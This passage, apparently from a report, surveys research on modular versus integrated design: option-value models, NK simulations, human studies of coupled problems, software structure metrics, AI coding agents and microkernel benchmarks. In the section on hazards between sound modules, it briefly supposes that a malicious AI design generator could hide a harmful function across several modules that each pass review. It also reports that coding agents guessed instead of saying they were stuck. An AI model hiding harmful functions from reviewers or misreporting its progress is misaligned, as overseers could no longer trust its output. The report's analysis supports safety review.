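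Designers can also make several attempts at each module and keep the best. Baldwin and Clark write *Q*(*k*) for the average gain from *k* attempts, measured in standard deviations. If designers can fall back on the old version, *Q*(1) is 0.40, *Q*(2) is 0.68, *Q*(3) is 0.89 and *Q*(10) is 1.54. Three attempts at the undivided system therefore gain 8.9 points, slightly more than the 8.0 from a single attempt at each of the four modules. But the number of whole-system attempts needed to match the modular design rises quickly. Ten attempts at each module gain 30.8 points, and it would take nearly 600 attempts at the whole system to match them.

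### What weakens the option argument

Rodrigues and Armada (2005), in *The Valuation of Modular Projects*, list the assumptions behind these figures. They are that each module's value follows a normal distribution with variance proportional to the number of design tasks in the module, that the modules' values are uncorrelated, and that dividing the system doesn't change the distribution of its total value. Rodrigues and Armada consider some of these assumptions unrealistic, especially the lack of correlation.

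Correlation matters because the benefit comes from keeping the successes and discarding the failures in the same round. If all the modules depend on the same untested alloy, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and there will be less to separate. With a correlation of ρ between every pair of modules, and the same variance for the whole system as before, the total gain becomes

0.40*s*√(*j*/(1 + (*j* − 1)ρ)).

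For *s* = 10, this gives the following average gains from one attempt at each module:

| Modules | No correlation | Correlation of 0.5 | Perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 12.0 | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 16.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |

With a correlation of 0.5, one round offsets a penalty of only about 1 point in the four-module system, and dividing the system further adds almost nothing. With perfect correlation and equal risk, dividing the system has no benefit unless the modules are cheaper or more valuable for some other reason, as Rodrigues and Armada also find.

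They also argue that some of the value credited to modularity comes from having two designs to choose from. A company that develops a set of modules while keeping the option of an undivided system can choose whichever turns out better, but it would have a similar choice between two undivided designs. They therefore subtract the value of that choice to find the net value of splitting the system into modules.

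Modules also cost money to define and test. Gamba and Fusari (2009), in *Valuing modularity as a real option*, include the cost of working out the design rules, the shared requirements that let the modules fit together. This cost usually rises with the number of modules. If each module after the first costs 1 point in the example with no correlation, the net gain is 4.0 points for an undivided system, 5.0 for four modules and 4.0 for nine. Four is the best number because the benefit grows with the square root of the number of modules, while the cost grows linearly.

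The value also varies from module to module. Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, name three factors: how much the results of a redesign are likely to vary, how much each experiment costs, and how "visible" the module is to the rest of the system. Replacing a highly visible module may force changes in many others. A modularity rule would therefore create the most option value by isolating parts that are cheap to experiment on, have plenty of room for improvement, and affect few other parts.

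The hardest assumption to defend for physical machines is that the modules' values add up. It requires that designers can judge each new part on its own, confident that a better part makes a better machine. Back-loading, vibration or a shortage of space can make that untrue. Researchers have used a different kind of model to study what happens when parts interact.

### A model of interacting choices

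The motorcycle without a frame shows the difficulty on a small scale. Suppose that its designer has two choices to make, with these (invented) performance scores:

| | Thin engine casing | Reinforced engine casing |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate frame** | 60 | 55 |
| **No frame** | 10 | 80 |

The designer starts with a separate frame and a thin casing, a design that scores 60. Reinforcing the casing only adds weight, so the score falls to 55. Removing the frame leaves a motorcycle too weak to ride, which scores 10. The starting design is a local peak because no single change improves it. A designer who tries one change at a time will stop there, and so will two teams that each control one of the parts, even though changing both parts together would raise the score to 80. Function sharing often requires such joint changes, so a limited search can easily miss the best integral design.

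The NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman developed to study evolution, extends this to many choices. *N* is the number of choices, each with two settings, and *K* is the number of other choices that affect each one's contribution. For each choice, a computer draws a random contribution between 0 and 1 for every combination of its own setting and the settings of the *K* others. The performance of the whole design is the average of the *N* contributions. If *K* is zero, changing one choice at a time always leads to the best design. As *K* rises, there are more local peaks where a search can get stuck.

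### Too many modules and too few

Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, used a version of this model to ask what happens when designers divide a problem in the wrong places. Their simulated system had 30 choices in five groups of six. The choices within each group depended strongly on one another, but only a few links connected the groups, so the system was nearly decomposable.

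The simulated designers did not know this. They divided the 30 choices equally among 1, 3, 5, 6, 10, 15 or 30 teams. In each period, every team tried reversing one of its choices at random and kept the change if it improved the team's own module, even if it made the rest of the system worse. Ethiraj and Levinthal averaged the results of 100 runs, each with new random contributions.

Five teams, the number that matched the real structure, did best over 100 periods and levelled off at 0.680, compared with about 0.5 for a random design. Results for three and six teams were statistically indistinguishable from those for five. A single team responsible for the whole system reached 0.663. Thirty teams with one choice each did far worse, fluctuating between 0.565 and 0.575, because they kept undoing one another's improvements.

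The single team was slower for two reasons. It tried one change per period while the five teams tried five, and it kept a change only if the average performance of the whole system rose, which ruled out some changes that a smaller team would have accepted. But it was still improving after 100 periods, and by period 1,000 it had reached 0.6847, according to a footnote, slightly above the level at which the five teams had stopped. Ethiraj and Levinthal do not say whether this small difference is statistically significant, but the single team's catching up shows that much of the early advantage of dividing the work came from speed.

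Neither approach came close to the best possible design, which would score roughly 0.77, assuming that groups are not linked and that every choice depends on all the others in its group. A better search method could therefore have raised the score by far more than the 0.017 difference between five teams and one after 100 periods.

Ethiraj and Levinthal simulated ten firms that could copy modules from one another. When firms could improve only by copying, having too many modules was better than having too few, because copying a large module is more likely to bring in bad choices along with the good ones. When firms could also change their own modules, those with five modules reached 0.718. Most of the others reached between 0.69 and 0.71, but those with 15 or 30 modules barely improved on their starting point. Their small modules changed so often that a copied module no longer suited the system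 that received it.

Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude from these results that designers who are unsure where the natural boundaries lie should err towards integration. This is a warning for any rule that requires very small modules. However, their simulation kept the product the same and changed only the division of work, so the results show what happens when designers treat interdependent parts as independent. They do not measure how much performance a product loses by being built in a modular way.

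Ethiraj and Levinthal's main example is Intel's Itanium processor, whose development went wrong in this way. Separate groups in a team of up to 500 people designed the chip's modules. When the chief designer first put the modules together in 1996, they took up far more silicon than Intel could manufacture economically. The groups tried to shrink their modules, which kept growing as engineers added detail, and Intel had to adopt a new manufacturing process to make the chip fit. Engineers then sped up the slowest signals, but many of their changes disrupted the timing in other modules.

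Other simulations differ on how harmful it is to have too many modules. Stefano Brusoni and colleagues, in *The value and costs of modularity* (2007), also found that smaller modules speed up the search but tend to trap it in inferior designs. In their model, though, dividing a problem too finely helped when the problem was complex and stable, and hurt when it was simple and changed rapidly, which is where one might have expected modularity to help most. The best degree of division therefore seems to depend on details of the model, and it would be unwise to take a recommended number of modules from any of these simulations.

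*Vanishing hands?* (Press and Geipel, 2010) used an NK simulation to vary both the product and the way people organised the work. In one version, the departments of a firm always supplied the same product. In the other, independent manufacturers designed their parts to suit the best product on the market, then teamed up with suppliers of similar rank. Independent manufacturers produced better products when few dependences crossed the boundaries between parts, and firms with fixed departments did better when many did. An independent manufacturer could judge a new part accurately only if the part's quality did not depend much on parts that other manufacturers were still changing. A rule that relies on replacement parts from independent suppliers would face the same difficulty wherever the interfaces omitted important dependences.

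### Evolution towards modular designs

In the simulations so far, the researchers decided how to divide the problem. Two studies of simulated evolution produced modular designs without requiring them.

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon, in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), evolved small electronic circuits by repeatedly copying the more successful ones with random changes. In one experiment, the circuit had to compare two pairs of inputs and combine the results. With a fixed goal, the evolved circuits worked but had no clear modules. Kashtan and Alon then switched every 20 generations between two goals that required the same comparisons but combined them differently. The circuits developed a module for each comparison and adapted quickly after each switch, because only the combining step had to change. When the goal stopped changing, the circuits gradually lost their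 modular structure.

That last result suggests that modularity helped the circuits change but did little for their performance at a fixed task. The result also depended on the goals having parts in common, so constantly changing requirements would not favour modular designs if each new requirement were unrelated to the last.

Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson found another cause of modularity in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013). They evolved networks to recognise patterns on the left and right sides of a small artificial retina. One group evolved for performance alone. The other also evolved to keep the total cost of connections low, and it became much more modular even though the goal never changed. Its networks also adapted faster to new tasks.

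Connections have drawbacks in real products too, since wires take up space and pipe joints need seals. A design generator that penalises these drawbacks might therefore produce fairly modular designs without a rule requiring modularity. But the retina task divided naturally into left and right halves, so a connection between the halves was mostly a waste. In a motorcycle without a frame, the shared casing saves more weight than it adds, so the same effort to avoid waste would favour integration.

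### What a stronger searcher changes

A stronger searcher has less need of modules to find a good design, but it cannot raise the best score a modular design can reach. In an invented example, the best integral design scores 100 and the best modular one 95. A search with effort *k* reaches 100 − 20/*k* in the integral case and 95 − 10/*k* in the modular case, because the modular problem is easier. With an effort of 1, the modular design leads by 85 to 80. With an effort of 2, both score 90. With an effort of 10, the integral design leads by 98 to 94, and its lead approaches 5 points as effort increases. With other numbers, the integral design still overtakes the modular one whenever its best possible score is higher and the search eventually gets close to it.

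The option model gives the opposite result. As the number of attempts rises from one to ten, the lead of the four-module system grows from 4.0 to 15.4 points. This is because a normal distribution has no upper limit, so there is always a better version of every module to find. That assumption is reasonable for a young technology with a lot of room to improve, but much less reasonable for rocket stages and aircraft engines already close to a physical limit, the products for which integration is most valuable.

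It may also be a long time before search is strong enough for integral designs to win. Thirty choices with two settings each allow about a billion designs, and a computer could check them all if each check took a microsecond. A hundred such choices allow about 10³⁰ designs, which no computer could check one by one. If the hundred choices form ten independent modules of ten, a computer has to check only 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 module designs. A good search method doesn't need to check every design, but highly integrated problems remain hard, and even a very capable AI system might find better designs by dividing the problem up. It could do this without making the product itself modular, by searching the parts separately at first and then adjusting them together.

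A capable searcher would also be better at finding the natural boundaries between modules. Ethiraj and Levinthal cite work suggesting that no company could expect to find the optimal division of a complex product. An AI system that could simulate the product might at least detect the kind of dependences that surprised the Itanium team, and so propose modules that sacrifice less performance. This could shrink the penalty for dividing a product badly, though the gap between the best possible modular and integral designs would stay the same.

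The option to replace parts also loses some of its value if an AI system can predict the results of a redesign. In *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics*, Baldwin and Clark list the conditions under which a design process contains options, including that nobody knows the outcome beforehand and that the process is costly. If a system could accurately simulate thousands of complete designs for almost nothing, it could discard the failures before anyone built them. The ability to keep the successful half of a failed machine would then be worth little.

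Simulation cannot remove every uncertainty, however. *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (Baldwin and Clark, 2006) gives three reasons for making designs modular: to keep complexity manageable, to let people work in parallel and to accommodate future uncertainty. A powerful design generator would have less need of modules for the first two reasons, but it may not know what users will want in ten years or which component will turn out to be faulty. Even if it could redesign an integral machine in a few minutes, the owner might have to buy a whole new machine, whereas a modular design would let them replace a single part.

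## Whether modularity helps people understand and change a design

The safety case for modularity depends on whether it helps people check and repair designs, but its advocates often conflate the abilities to solve a design problem, replace a part, and find a hidden hazard. Experiments show that people solve small problems much faster when the variables are independent, and records from software companies suggest that programmers change loosely connected code more easily. There is far less evidence that modularity helps people find hidden hazards.

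### Solving problems with coupled variables

Frey and Hirschi (2002), in *The Effects of Coupling on Parameter Design*, reduced design to a task with sliders and gauges. Twelve people each worked alone at a screen with two to five sliders and the same number of gauges. They had to move the sliders until every gauge was inside a target range covering 5% of its scale. The gauges changed only when the person pressed a button, much as an engineer learns the effect of a change only by running a test. They could not use pens, paper or a calculator. Each slider moved one gauge in the uncoupled problems and several gauges, often by similar amounts, in the coupled problems.

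A small example shows why coupling is a nuisance. Suppose that two gauges, *y*₁ and *y*₂, respond to two sliders, *x*₁ and *x*₂, as follows:

*y*₁ = 0.8*x*₁ − 0.6*x*₂
*y*₂ = 0.6*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂

The first gauge has to rise by 1 unit while the second stays where it is. Moving *x*₁ by 1.25 corrects the first gauge but pushes the second off by 0.75. Correcting the second with *x*₂ then pushes the first off by 0.56. Each correction leaves an error three quarters the size of the last, so someone who corrects one gauge at a time needs 11 moves to get both within 0.05 of their targets. If each slider moved only its own gauge, one move would be enough.

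With two variables, people mostly avoided this trap. Once they had tried each slider, they seemed to know how it affected both gauges, and most of their later moves brought them closer to the target. They averaged 40 seconds on the coupled problems and 24 seconds on the uncoupled ones.

With three or more coupled variables, their behaviour changed. In one typical attempt, almost half the moves led away from the target. Some people got two gauges right while the other gauges were still far off, then had to start again. Each additional coupled variable multiplied the time by about 3.4, so a problem with five took roughly 39 times (3.4³) as long as a problem with two. In the uncoupled problems, the time rose only in proportion to the number of variables. Frey and Hirschi left out problems with six variables because so many people had given up on them in frustration during pilot tests.

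A computer can solve these problems easily. The standard method for solving *n* linear equations takes a number of steps roughly proportional to *n*³, so going from two variables to five multiplies the work by about 16. Frey and Hirschi conclude that designers should avoid coupling because human cognition is limited, and that Suh was wrong to treat the advice as a self-evident principle. If they are right, a design generator could produce and tune a coupled design that its human reviewers would find very hard to adjust.

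### The added cost of teamwork

Engineers usually design complex products in teams, so some of the difficulty of a coupled problem may come from having to coordinate. Grogan and de Weck (2016), in *Collaboration and complexity*, used a similar task to separate the effect of coupling from that of coordination. They recruited ten groups of three people, mostly graduate engineering students at MIT, and gave each group 42 problems, some for one person and others for two or three. Teammates could talk but could not see one another's screens, and the software showed no numbers from which they could calculate the answer.

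These are the median times in seconds:

| | One person | Two people | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three uncoupled variables** | 14 | 32 | 33 |
| **Three coupled variables** | 37 | 128 | 132 |
| **Four coupled variables** | 106 | 341 | 653 |

Grogan and de Weck then adjusted for practice, differences between groups and the width of the target range. Each extra coupled variable increased the time by 185%, compared with 31% for each extra uncoupled variable. The coupled figure is somewhat lower than Frey and Hirschi's, perhaps because the gauges updated without a button press. Three people took about 2.7 times as long as one person on an uncoupled problem and 4.9 times as long on a coupled one. Since all three were working, the total labour was about 8 and 15 times as great. The effect of team size did not depend detectably on the number of variables, so a team given a large coupled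 problem faces the full increase in time from both the extra people and the extra variables.

Teams were slow even on uncoupled problems because of how Grogan and de Weck divided the work. One person might control a slider while another watched the gauge it moved. In a well-organised modular project, the same person would control the slider and watch the gauge, and three people could work in parallel with little discussion. Modularity therefore saves the most time when work is divided along the same lines as the product.

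Both experiments used abstract problems with exactly one solution, unlike most engineering problems. Real designs are usually only partly coupled, and an engineer who knows how a gearbox works does not need trial and error to learn what each dimension does. Grogan and de Weck also restricted communication on purpose, so they regard the extra effort they measured for teamwork as an upper bound. They cite a less artificial task, in which people assembled models of molecules. Effort rose with the 1.48th power of a measure of structural complexity, so doubling the complexity multiplied the effort by about 2.8.

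Flager, Gerber and Kallman (2014), in *Measuring the impact of scale and coupling on solution quality*, gave university students building-design problems and measured how good their solutions were. Quality fell exponentially as the number of variables rose. Coupling had a comparable effect in problems with two or three variables, but it mattered less as problems grew, whereas Frey and Hirschi had found that it mattered more.

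The most likely explanation is that the experiments measured different things. Grogan and de Weck describe the building problems as allowing a fixed amount of effort, while people working on the slider problems could continue until they succeeded. Suppose a large problem would take 20 minutes without coupling and three hours with it. If everyone has to stop after five minutes, they will hand in poor solutions to both versions, and the difference in difficulty will barely show. A building design can also be reasonably good without being the best, whereas each gauge in the slider problems is either in its target range or not.

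This matters for reviewers, who often work to a deadline. Making a large design modular may not help them much if they still have too little time to study it. That problem could be common, given the volume of AI output awaiting review.

### How many interactions people can follow

Reviewers often have to work out what a design will do without adjusting anything. *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) tested how many interacting variables people can relate at once. In a machine, the effect of coolant flow on temperature might depend on the motor's speed, which is a two-way interaction. If the strength of that dependence varies with the load, the interaction is three-way. Participants saw bar graphs of interactions like these, on everyday topics such as cake preferences, and chose the wording that matched each graph.

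Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions. On five-way interactions, people did no better than chance. Halford and colleagues conclude that a structure with four variables is about the most a person can process.

The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all with experience of reading such data, according to a passage from the study's method section that appears under Raemon (2019), *What experiments would demonstrate "upper limits of augmented working memory?"*, a question on the forum LessWrong. The researchers kept the number of bars and the amount of text as equal as they could in the main comparisons. For example, they compared one three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions that together used the same number of bars. The extra difficulty therefore came mainly from having to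 relate more variables at once. The graph stayed in view, so the difficulty was not a failure of memory.

According to a statement from the University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked, people's confidence fell along with their performance. This is mildly reassuring, since a reviewer who knows they don't understand a design can ask for help or refuse to approve it.

These results favour modules with few interacting variables, but they do not limit a module to four parts, because people can treat a familiar combination as a single item. An engineer who has used springs for years thinks of a spring's stiffness without keeping track of the wire's thickness, the coil's diameter and the number of turns. This works only if those details affect the rest of the machine through the stiffness alone.

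It is also unclear how much diagrams and other aids raise the limit. Raemon describes a diagram of the causes of workers' productivity. He could understand any part of it, but he could not explain the whole even while looking at it. That is only one person's experience, but someone reviewing a machine could easily understand every module and still be unable to predict what the whole machine will do.

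### Propagation cost

A large program has thousands of files, compared with the handful of variables in a laboratory problem. To study programs of this size, researchers need a measure of how far the effects of a change can spread. Alan MacCormack, John Rusnak and Carliss Baldwin developed one called propagation cost, which they calculate from a design structure matrix.

For a system with *n* components, let *V*ᵢⱼ be 1 if a change to component *j* could affect component *i*, either directly or through a chain of other components, and 0 if it could not. Every component counts as affecting itself. The propagation cost is the share of all *n*² entries that are 1:

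propagation cost = (1/*n*²) Σ *V*ᵢⱼ.

In a chain of four components, A, B, C and D, a change to one can affect the next. Counting the component itself, a change to A can reach four components, a change to B three, C two and D one. The propagation cost is (4 + 3 + 2 + 1)/16 = 10/16, or 62.5%. If the components instead form two separate pairs, with A affecting B and C affecting D, the propagation cost is (2 + 1 + 2 + 1)/16 = 6/16, or 37.5%.

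Adding one link, from B to C, turns the pairs into the chain. Adding another from D back to A creates a loop in which every component can affect every other, and the propagation cost rises to 100%. The two trailers described earlier differ even more. The modular one, with its single dependence, scores 5/16, or 31%, while the integral one scores 100% even though it lacks three of the twelve possible direct dependences.

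The measure gives a rare, minor effect the same weight as a certain and serious one. It also falls automatically as a system gets larger, because *n* components with no links score 1/*n*. Comparisons are therefore fair only between systems of similar size. Like any measure based on the matrix, it misses dependences that nobody has recorded.

### What software records show

In *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006), MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin applied the measure to Mozilla, the web browser whose code Netscape released to the public in 1998, and Linux, an operating system that volunteers in many places had built. The versions they compared had about 1,700 files each. The propagation cost was about 17% for Mozilla and 5% for Linux, so a change to an average file could reach about 290 files in Mozilla and 85 in Linux.

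Later in 1998, Mozilla's developers reorganised the code to make it more modular, and its propagation cost fell below 3%, lower than that of Linux. This shows that a web browser does not need code as entangled as the original, and that a fairly small team can remove a great deal of coupling from a large program within months. The study measured the code's structure, but did not test whether programmers understood the new version better or whether the browser ran slower.

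Daniel Sturtevant came closer to measuring the benefit in his MIT doctoral thesis, *System Design and the Cost of Architectural Complexity* (2013). He studied eight versions of a commercial product from one software company, and used the dependencies between its files to separate a tightly interconnected core from the periphery. He then compared the parts using the company's records of defects, programmers' output and staff departures. He estimated that differences in architectural complexity could account for a halving of productivity, a threefold increase in the density of defects and a tenfold increase in staff turnover.

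These effects are large, and they concern changing a design, which a modularity rule is supposed to make easier. However, the company did not assign its code to the core at random. Core files may perform the hardest tasks, in which case they would have more defects however the programmers arranged them. Statistical adjustments can remove only some of this bias. All the evidence also comes from one company's software.

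### Missed connections in a jet engine

Some of the best records for a physical machine come from the development of a Pratt & Whitney jet engine, which Manuel Sosa, Steven Eppinger and Craig Rowles described in two papers published in 2003 and 2004. They divided the engine into eight subsystems with 54 components, each designed by one team. Six subsystems, including the fan, the compressors and the turbines, were modular, meaning that most of their connections were internal. The other two were "integrative", because their connections spread throughout the engine. One contained mechanical components such as shafts and bearings, and the other external pipes and controls.

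The researchers asked engineers which components depended on each other, and asked the teams which other teams they had consulted about technical matters. Of the 569 dependencies they identified, 220 (39%) were between components whose teams had not reported talking to each other. Some of these gaps were probably harmless, for example where two teams used a standard interface or a third team passed on the information.

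Teams were more likely to miss a dependence if it crossed the boundary between subsystems, especially if the subsystems were modular. Teams working on the integrative subsystems seem to have expected such dependences and looked for them. This weakens the case that modularity helps people inspect a design, because a boundary that lets engineers concentrate on one part also gives them less reason to think about what crosses it.

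### Hazards between sound modules

A reviewer looking for a hidden hazard may not know what form it takes or whether there is one at all. This makes the task different from solving a problem by moving sliders, where the person knows the target and can see whether they have reached it, and from replacing a part, where the person knows which part to replace.

As with the Saturn V's pogo vibration, modules that are sound on their own can be dangerous together. Imagine a motor that turns 50 times a second and, because of a slight imbalance, pushes on its bracket with a force of up to 20 newtons (N) at each turn. The motor passes its test because this vibration is within the permitted limit. The bracket passes because it can hold a steady load of 300 N. However, the bracket naturally vibrates at 50 cycles a second, so each push adds to the last. If the bracket has a damping ratio ζ of 0.02, which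 is typical of lightly damped metal structures, the vibration grows until the bracket bends as far as it would under a steady force of

20 N × 1/(2ζ) = 20 N × 25 = 500 N,

and it breaks. A reviewer could read both test reports carefully without finding anything wrong, because neither specification mentions the bracket's natural frequency.

NASA probably lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 through a similar interaction. Sensors in the legs were meant to detect touchdown so that the software could switch off the descent engines. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the jolt produced a brief signal of a kind engineers already knew about, but the software's written requirements did not include ignoring it. The legs, sensors and software each worked as specified, but investigators concluded that the software had most likely treated the jolt as a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres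 above the surface.

The same interactions could occur in an integral machine, so they are not a reason to prefer an integral design. Modularity makes them somewhat easier to find, because engineers can measure what passes between two parts at their interface and swap modules to find out which combination causes a problem. The particular danger of modularity is that reviewers may become too confident in the whole machine after each module passes inspection. Ten modules form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and testing each module separately covers none of these combinations. A malicious design generator could exploit this by spreading a harmful function across several modules that each also do their stated job.

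Researchers could test whether modularity helps reviewers by building modular and integral versions of the same machine, planting the same hazards in both, and counting how many the reviewers find in each. Such experiments seem to be very rare, and none of the laboratory studies above included a fault-finding task.

A study of software inspection provides some indirect evidence. In *Object-Oriented Inspection in the Face of Delocalisation* (2000), Alastair Dunsmore, Marc Roper and Murray Wood examined the faults that people had found hardest to detect in an inspection experiment. Inspectors needed information from several places in the program to recognise many of these faults. The researchers argued that object-oriented programming, which divides a program into many small units, is likely to scatter this information further. Their results suggest that dividing a program into smaller pieces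 can hide one kind of fault while making others easier to see. They did not compare modular and integral versions of one program, so the results do not show that dividing a program makes inspection worse overall.

### Whether modular code helps language models

Reviewers may increasingly use AI systems to check and repair designs, in which case it matters whether modularity helps those systems too. Language models can easily do some arithmetic that people find too hard, but they can process only a limited amount of text at once. The effect is easiest to test in software, because researchers can count how many tests a changed program passes.

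Kang, Seo and Kim (2024) reported an early, discouraging result in *Revisiting the Impact of Pursuing Modularity for Code Generation*. They showed models two example programs and then asked the models to solve a new programming problem. They scored each example's modularity by comparing its number of functions with an ideal number, which depended on how many independent paths the program could follow. To isolate the effect of modularity, they used an older model to rewrite programs in modular form. People then pasted the contents of each function back into the main program to produce a matching version without modules.

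The modular examples gave no consistent advantage. On one set of contest problems, they led to slightly worse results for four of the five models and slightly better results for the fifth. The newest of these models, GPT-4o-mini, solved 14.3% of the problems with modular examples and 14.4% with the others. On another set of problems, the modular examples led to slightly better results. In a separate test with 100 examples, greater modularity was associated with slightly worse performance.

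However, the experiment tested whether modular code is a better example for a model to imitate. No model had to change a large program, where modularity ought to help by reducing how much the model has to read. The examples were short enough to read in full, and the models were far weaker than those of 2026.

More recent studies have tested AI agents on real programs. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, made six pairs of programs that behaved the same way, one version tidy and the other full of repeated code, dead code and overlong functions. Across 660 trials, Claude Code passed the same share of tests on both versions. On the tidy versions, it used 7 to 8% less text and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells the tool they used to measure tidiness. They kept the overall architecture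 the same within each pair, so the study measured the effect of tidier code within a given set of modules.

More capable AI systems seem to be less affected by poor code. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) found that medium-sized models were significantly less likely to break a program while reorganising it if the code already scored well on a measure of how easily people can maintain it. Claude Code, which made more cautious changes, showed no significant difference.

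An AI system can be asked to divide a tangled design into modules. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) tested this in 49,240 runs on programs in C++, Java and Python. Without specific targets, the agent made mostly cosmetic changes. With feedback from a code-analysis tool, it made deeper changes but processed three to five times as much text. When the code was below a certain quality, which varied with the language, pushing the agent to break up tangled logic made it more likely to introduce errors. Requiring modularity from the start would therefore be safer than trying to add it to a badly tangled design later.

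AI systems may not produce good modules unprompted, either. *Hierarchical Evaluation of Software Design Capabilities of Large Language Models of Code* (2025) found that models understood the principles of modular design but applied them unreliably without guidance. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) had agents change programs that had passed their initial tests. The changes failed more often when another agent had written the original code than when a person had. Passing initial tests is therefore weak evidence that a program will be easy to change.

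### Dividing work among AI agents

In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent can edit one part of a program correctly only if it has the relevant facts about other parts, either in the text it is given or from its training. They invented four software libraries that no model could have seen and asked models to update programs to a new version. Without the rules for the new version, none of 154 attempts succeeded. When the models had the rules and the existing code, 299 of 300 attempts met at least nine of the twelve requirements. When facts were missing, agents often guessed instead of reporting that they were stuck.

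Dividing a task therefore helps only if facts that depend on one another stay together. In small exploratory trials, Mohammadi and colleagues found that splitting a tightly coupled task among several agents worsened the results, but splitting a set of independent repairs did not. They also note that a test or a written rule can couple two files that have no recorded link. Propagation cost would not capture such a connection.

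Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, had agents rebuild whole programs from their documentation and a working copy. In long runs rebuilding a tool that displays differences between files, a single agent put all 7,728 lines in one file. A team with a lead agent split its version across 22 files and passed clearly more tests for the same cost. In two other cases where the single agent had written modules itself, the team's advantage was small or negative. This fits the view that modular code helps, but the teams differed from the single agents in other ways, and Lyu and colleagues call the link between modularity and performance observational.

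Their record of what went wrong is more useful for judging a modularity rule. They traced 49 cases in which an edit broke something that had worked. In 30 of these, an agent had changed code that every input passed through, usually by adding an error check that then rejected valid inputs to other features. Fifteen of the 30 cases involved teams. In 14 of those, an agent tested the program after the edit, but no test used the kind of input that the program now rejected. In one run, an agent rebuilding a compiler added a check that rejected a string followed by a line break, which every import line contains. It then ran 27 tests, all on one-line programs.

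Another failure came from the way a team divided the work. The lead agent wrote the core of an interpreter for the programming language Lua and assigned each of the nine standard libraries to a different agent. A single agent did better overall, passing 76 tests that the team's version failed. Of these, 69 required two of the libraries to use the core's record of which functions were running. No agent had made that record available, because the connection was between modules and no agent was responsible for it.

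Meng and Jackson (2025), in *What You See Is What It Does*, propose a software structure that might prevent some of these failures. They would build software from independent services and write every interaction between them as an explicit rule, so that both people and language models could see what connects to what. This would be harder to do for machines, where heat and vibration pass between parts even if no rule describes them.

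## Measured penalties when the same function is built both ways

The most direct way to measure the modularity penalty is to build the same thing twice, once from separate modules and once as an integrated whole. Few manufacturers would pay to do this with an engine, but programmers do it fairly often, and biologists have done it with a set of bacterial genes. Measured penalties range from no loss to a loss of more than 90%. The first modular version was usually much worse than later ones, so an early comparison can greatly exaggerate the penalty.

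### What a microkernel does

An operating system's kernel is the program that controls the hardware for all the others. Linux has a monolithic kernel, in which the file system, network software and device drivers form one large program. These parts can call one another directly and read one another's data, but a fault in any of them can corrupt the rest. A microkernel keeps only a few basic functions, such as dividing up memory and passing messages. Everything else runs in separate programs called servers, which cannot access one another's memory.

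According to MIT's lecture notes *Operating System Organization, Microkernels* (2025), L4, a well-known family of microkernels, has about 13,000 lines of code and a few dozen commands, while Linux has more than 300 commands. Engineers can inspect, restart or replace each server in a microkernel system separately, which is similar to what a modularity rule would require of a machine.

The drawback of a microkernel is that its servers communicate by passing messages through the kernel, whereas the parts of a monolithic kernel use ordinary function calls. For each request, the processor has to switch from the first server to the kernel, then to the second server, and back again. In a slow method described by MIT, a request and its reply take eight crossings between a program and the kernel, and the kernel copies the data four times.

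In 1993, L4's designer, Jochen Liedtke, halved the number of crossings by combining the commands for sending a message and waiting for the next one. His kernel also copied data straight from sender to receiver and carried short messages in the processor's registers instead of memory. Together, these changes made messages about 20 times faster. In *On µ-Kernel Construction*, Liedtke blamed the inefficiency of earlier microkernels mostly on overloaded kernels and poor implementation rather than on the basic idea.

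### Linux with and without a microkernel

In *The Performance of µ-Kernel-Based Systems* (1997), Härtig, Hohmuth and colleagues tested whether a better microkernel would remove the penalty. On the same computer, they compared Linux running as a server on the L4 microkernel with ordinary Linux and with MkLinux, a version of Linux for an older microkernel called Mach. MkLinux could run as a separate server or inside the microkernel's own memory, which was faster but removed the protection between Linux and the microkernel.

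| | Ordinary Linux | Linux on L4 | Linux inside Mach | Linux on Mach, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simplest request (microseconds)** | 1.68 | 3.95 | 15.41 | 110.60 |
| **Most jobs per minute** | 130 | 123 | 95 | 81 |
| **Share of ordinary Linux's throughput** | 100% | 95% | 73% | 62% |

The simplest request took 2.4 times as long on L4 as on ordinary Linux, but throughput fell by only 5% because programs spend most of their time on other work. For example, if requests take up 4% of a program's time, making them 2.4 times as long adds about 6% to the total. Härtig and colleagues put the typical penalty at 5 to 10%.

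Linux running outside the Mach microkernel reached 62% of native Linux's throughput. Moving it inside the kernel removed the boundary between them and raised throughput to 73%. Linux on the L4 microkernel reached 95% with the boundary still in place, so most of Mach's penalty came from its slow interface rather than from the boundary itself.

The team's own first attempt also performed poorly. It copied ordinary Linux's memory layout, which forced the processor to discard its stored memory addresses at every request. As a result, the simplest request took 18 microseconds instead of 4. The team later admitted that a short calculation would have revealed the problem before they wrote any code.

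The comparison was fairly well controlled, although the versions of Linux differed slightly and MkLinux's developers had adjusted its memory system to suit Mach, which should have helped MkLinux. But Linux itself, with more than 330,000 lines of code including drivers, remained a single module. The experiment therefore measured the penalty for one boundary beneath Linux and did not measure the effect of separating the file system from the network software. In *Re: Benchmarks*, a message to a mailing list, the Linux developer Ingo Molnar (1997) called the paper largely misleading. In his opinion, L4 in this form was just a library that passed on Linux's system calls.

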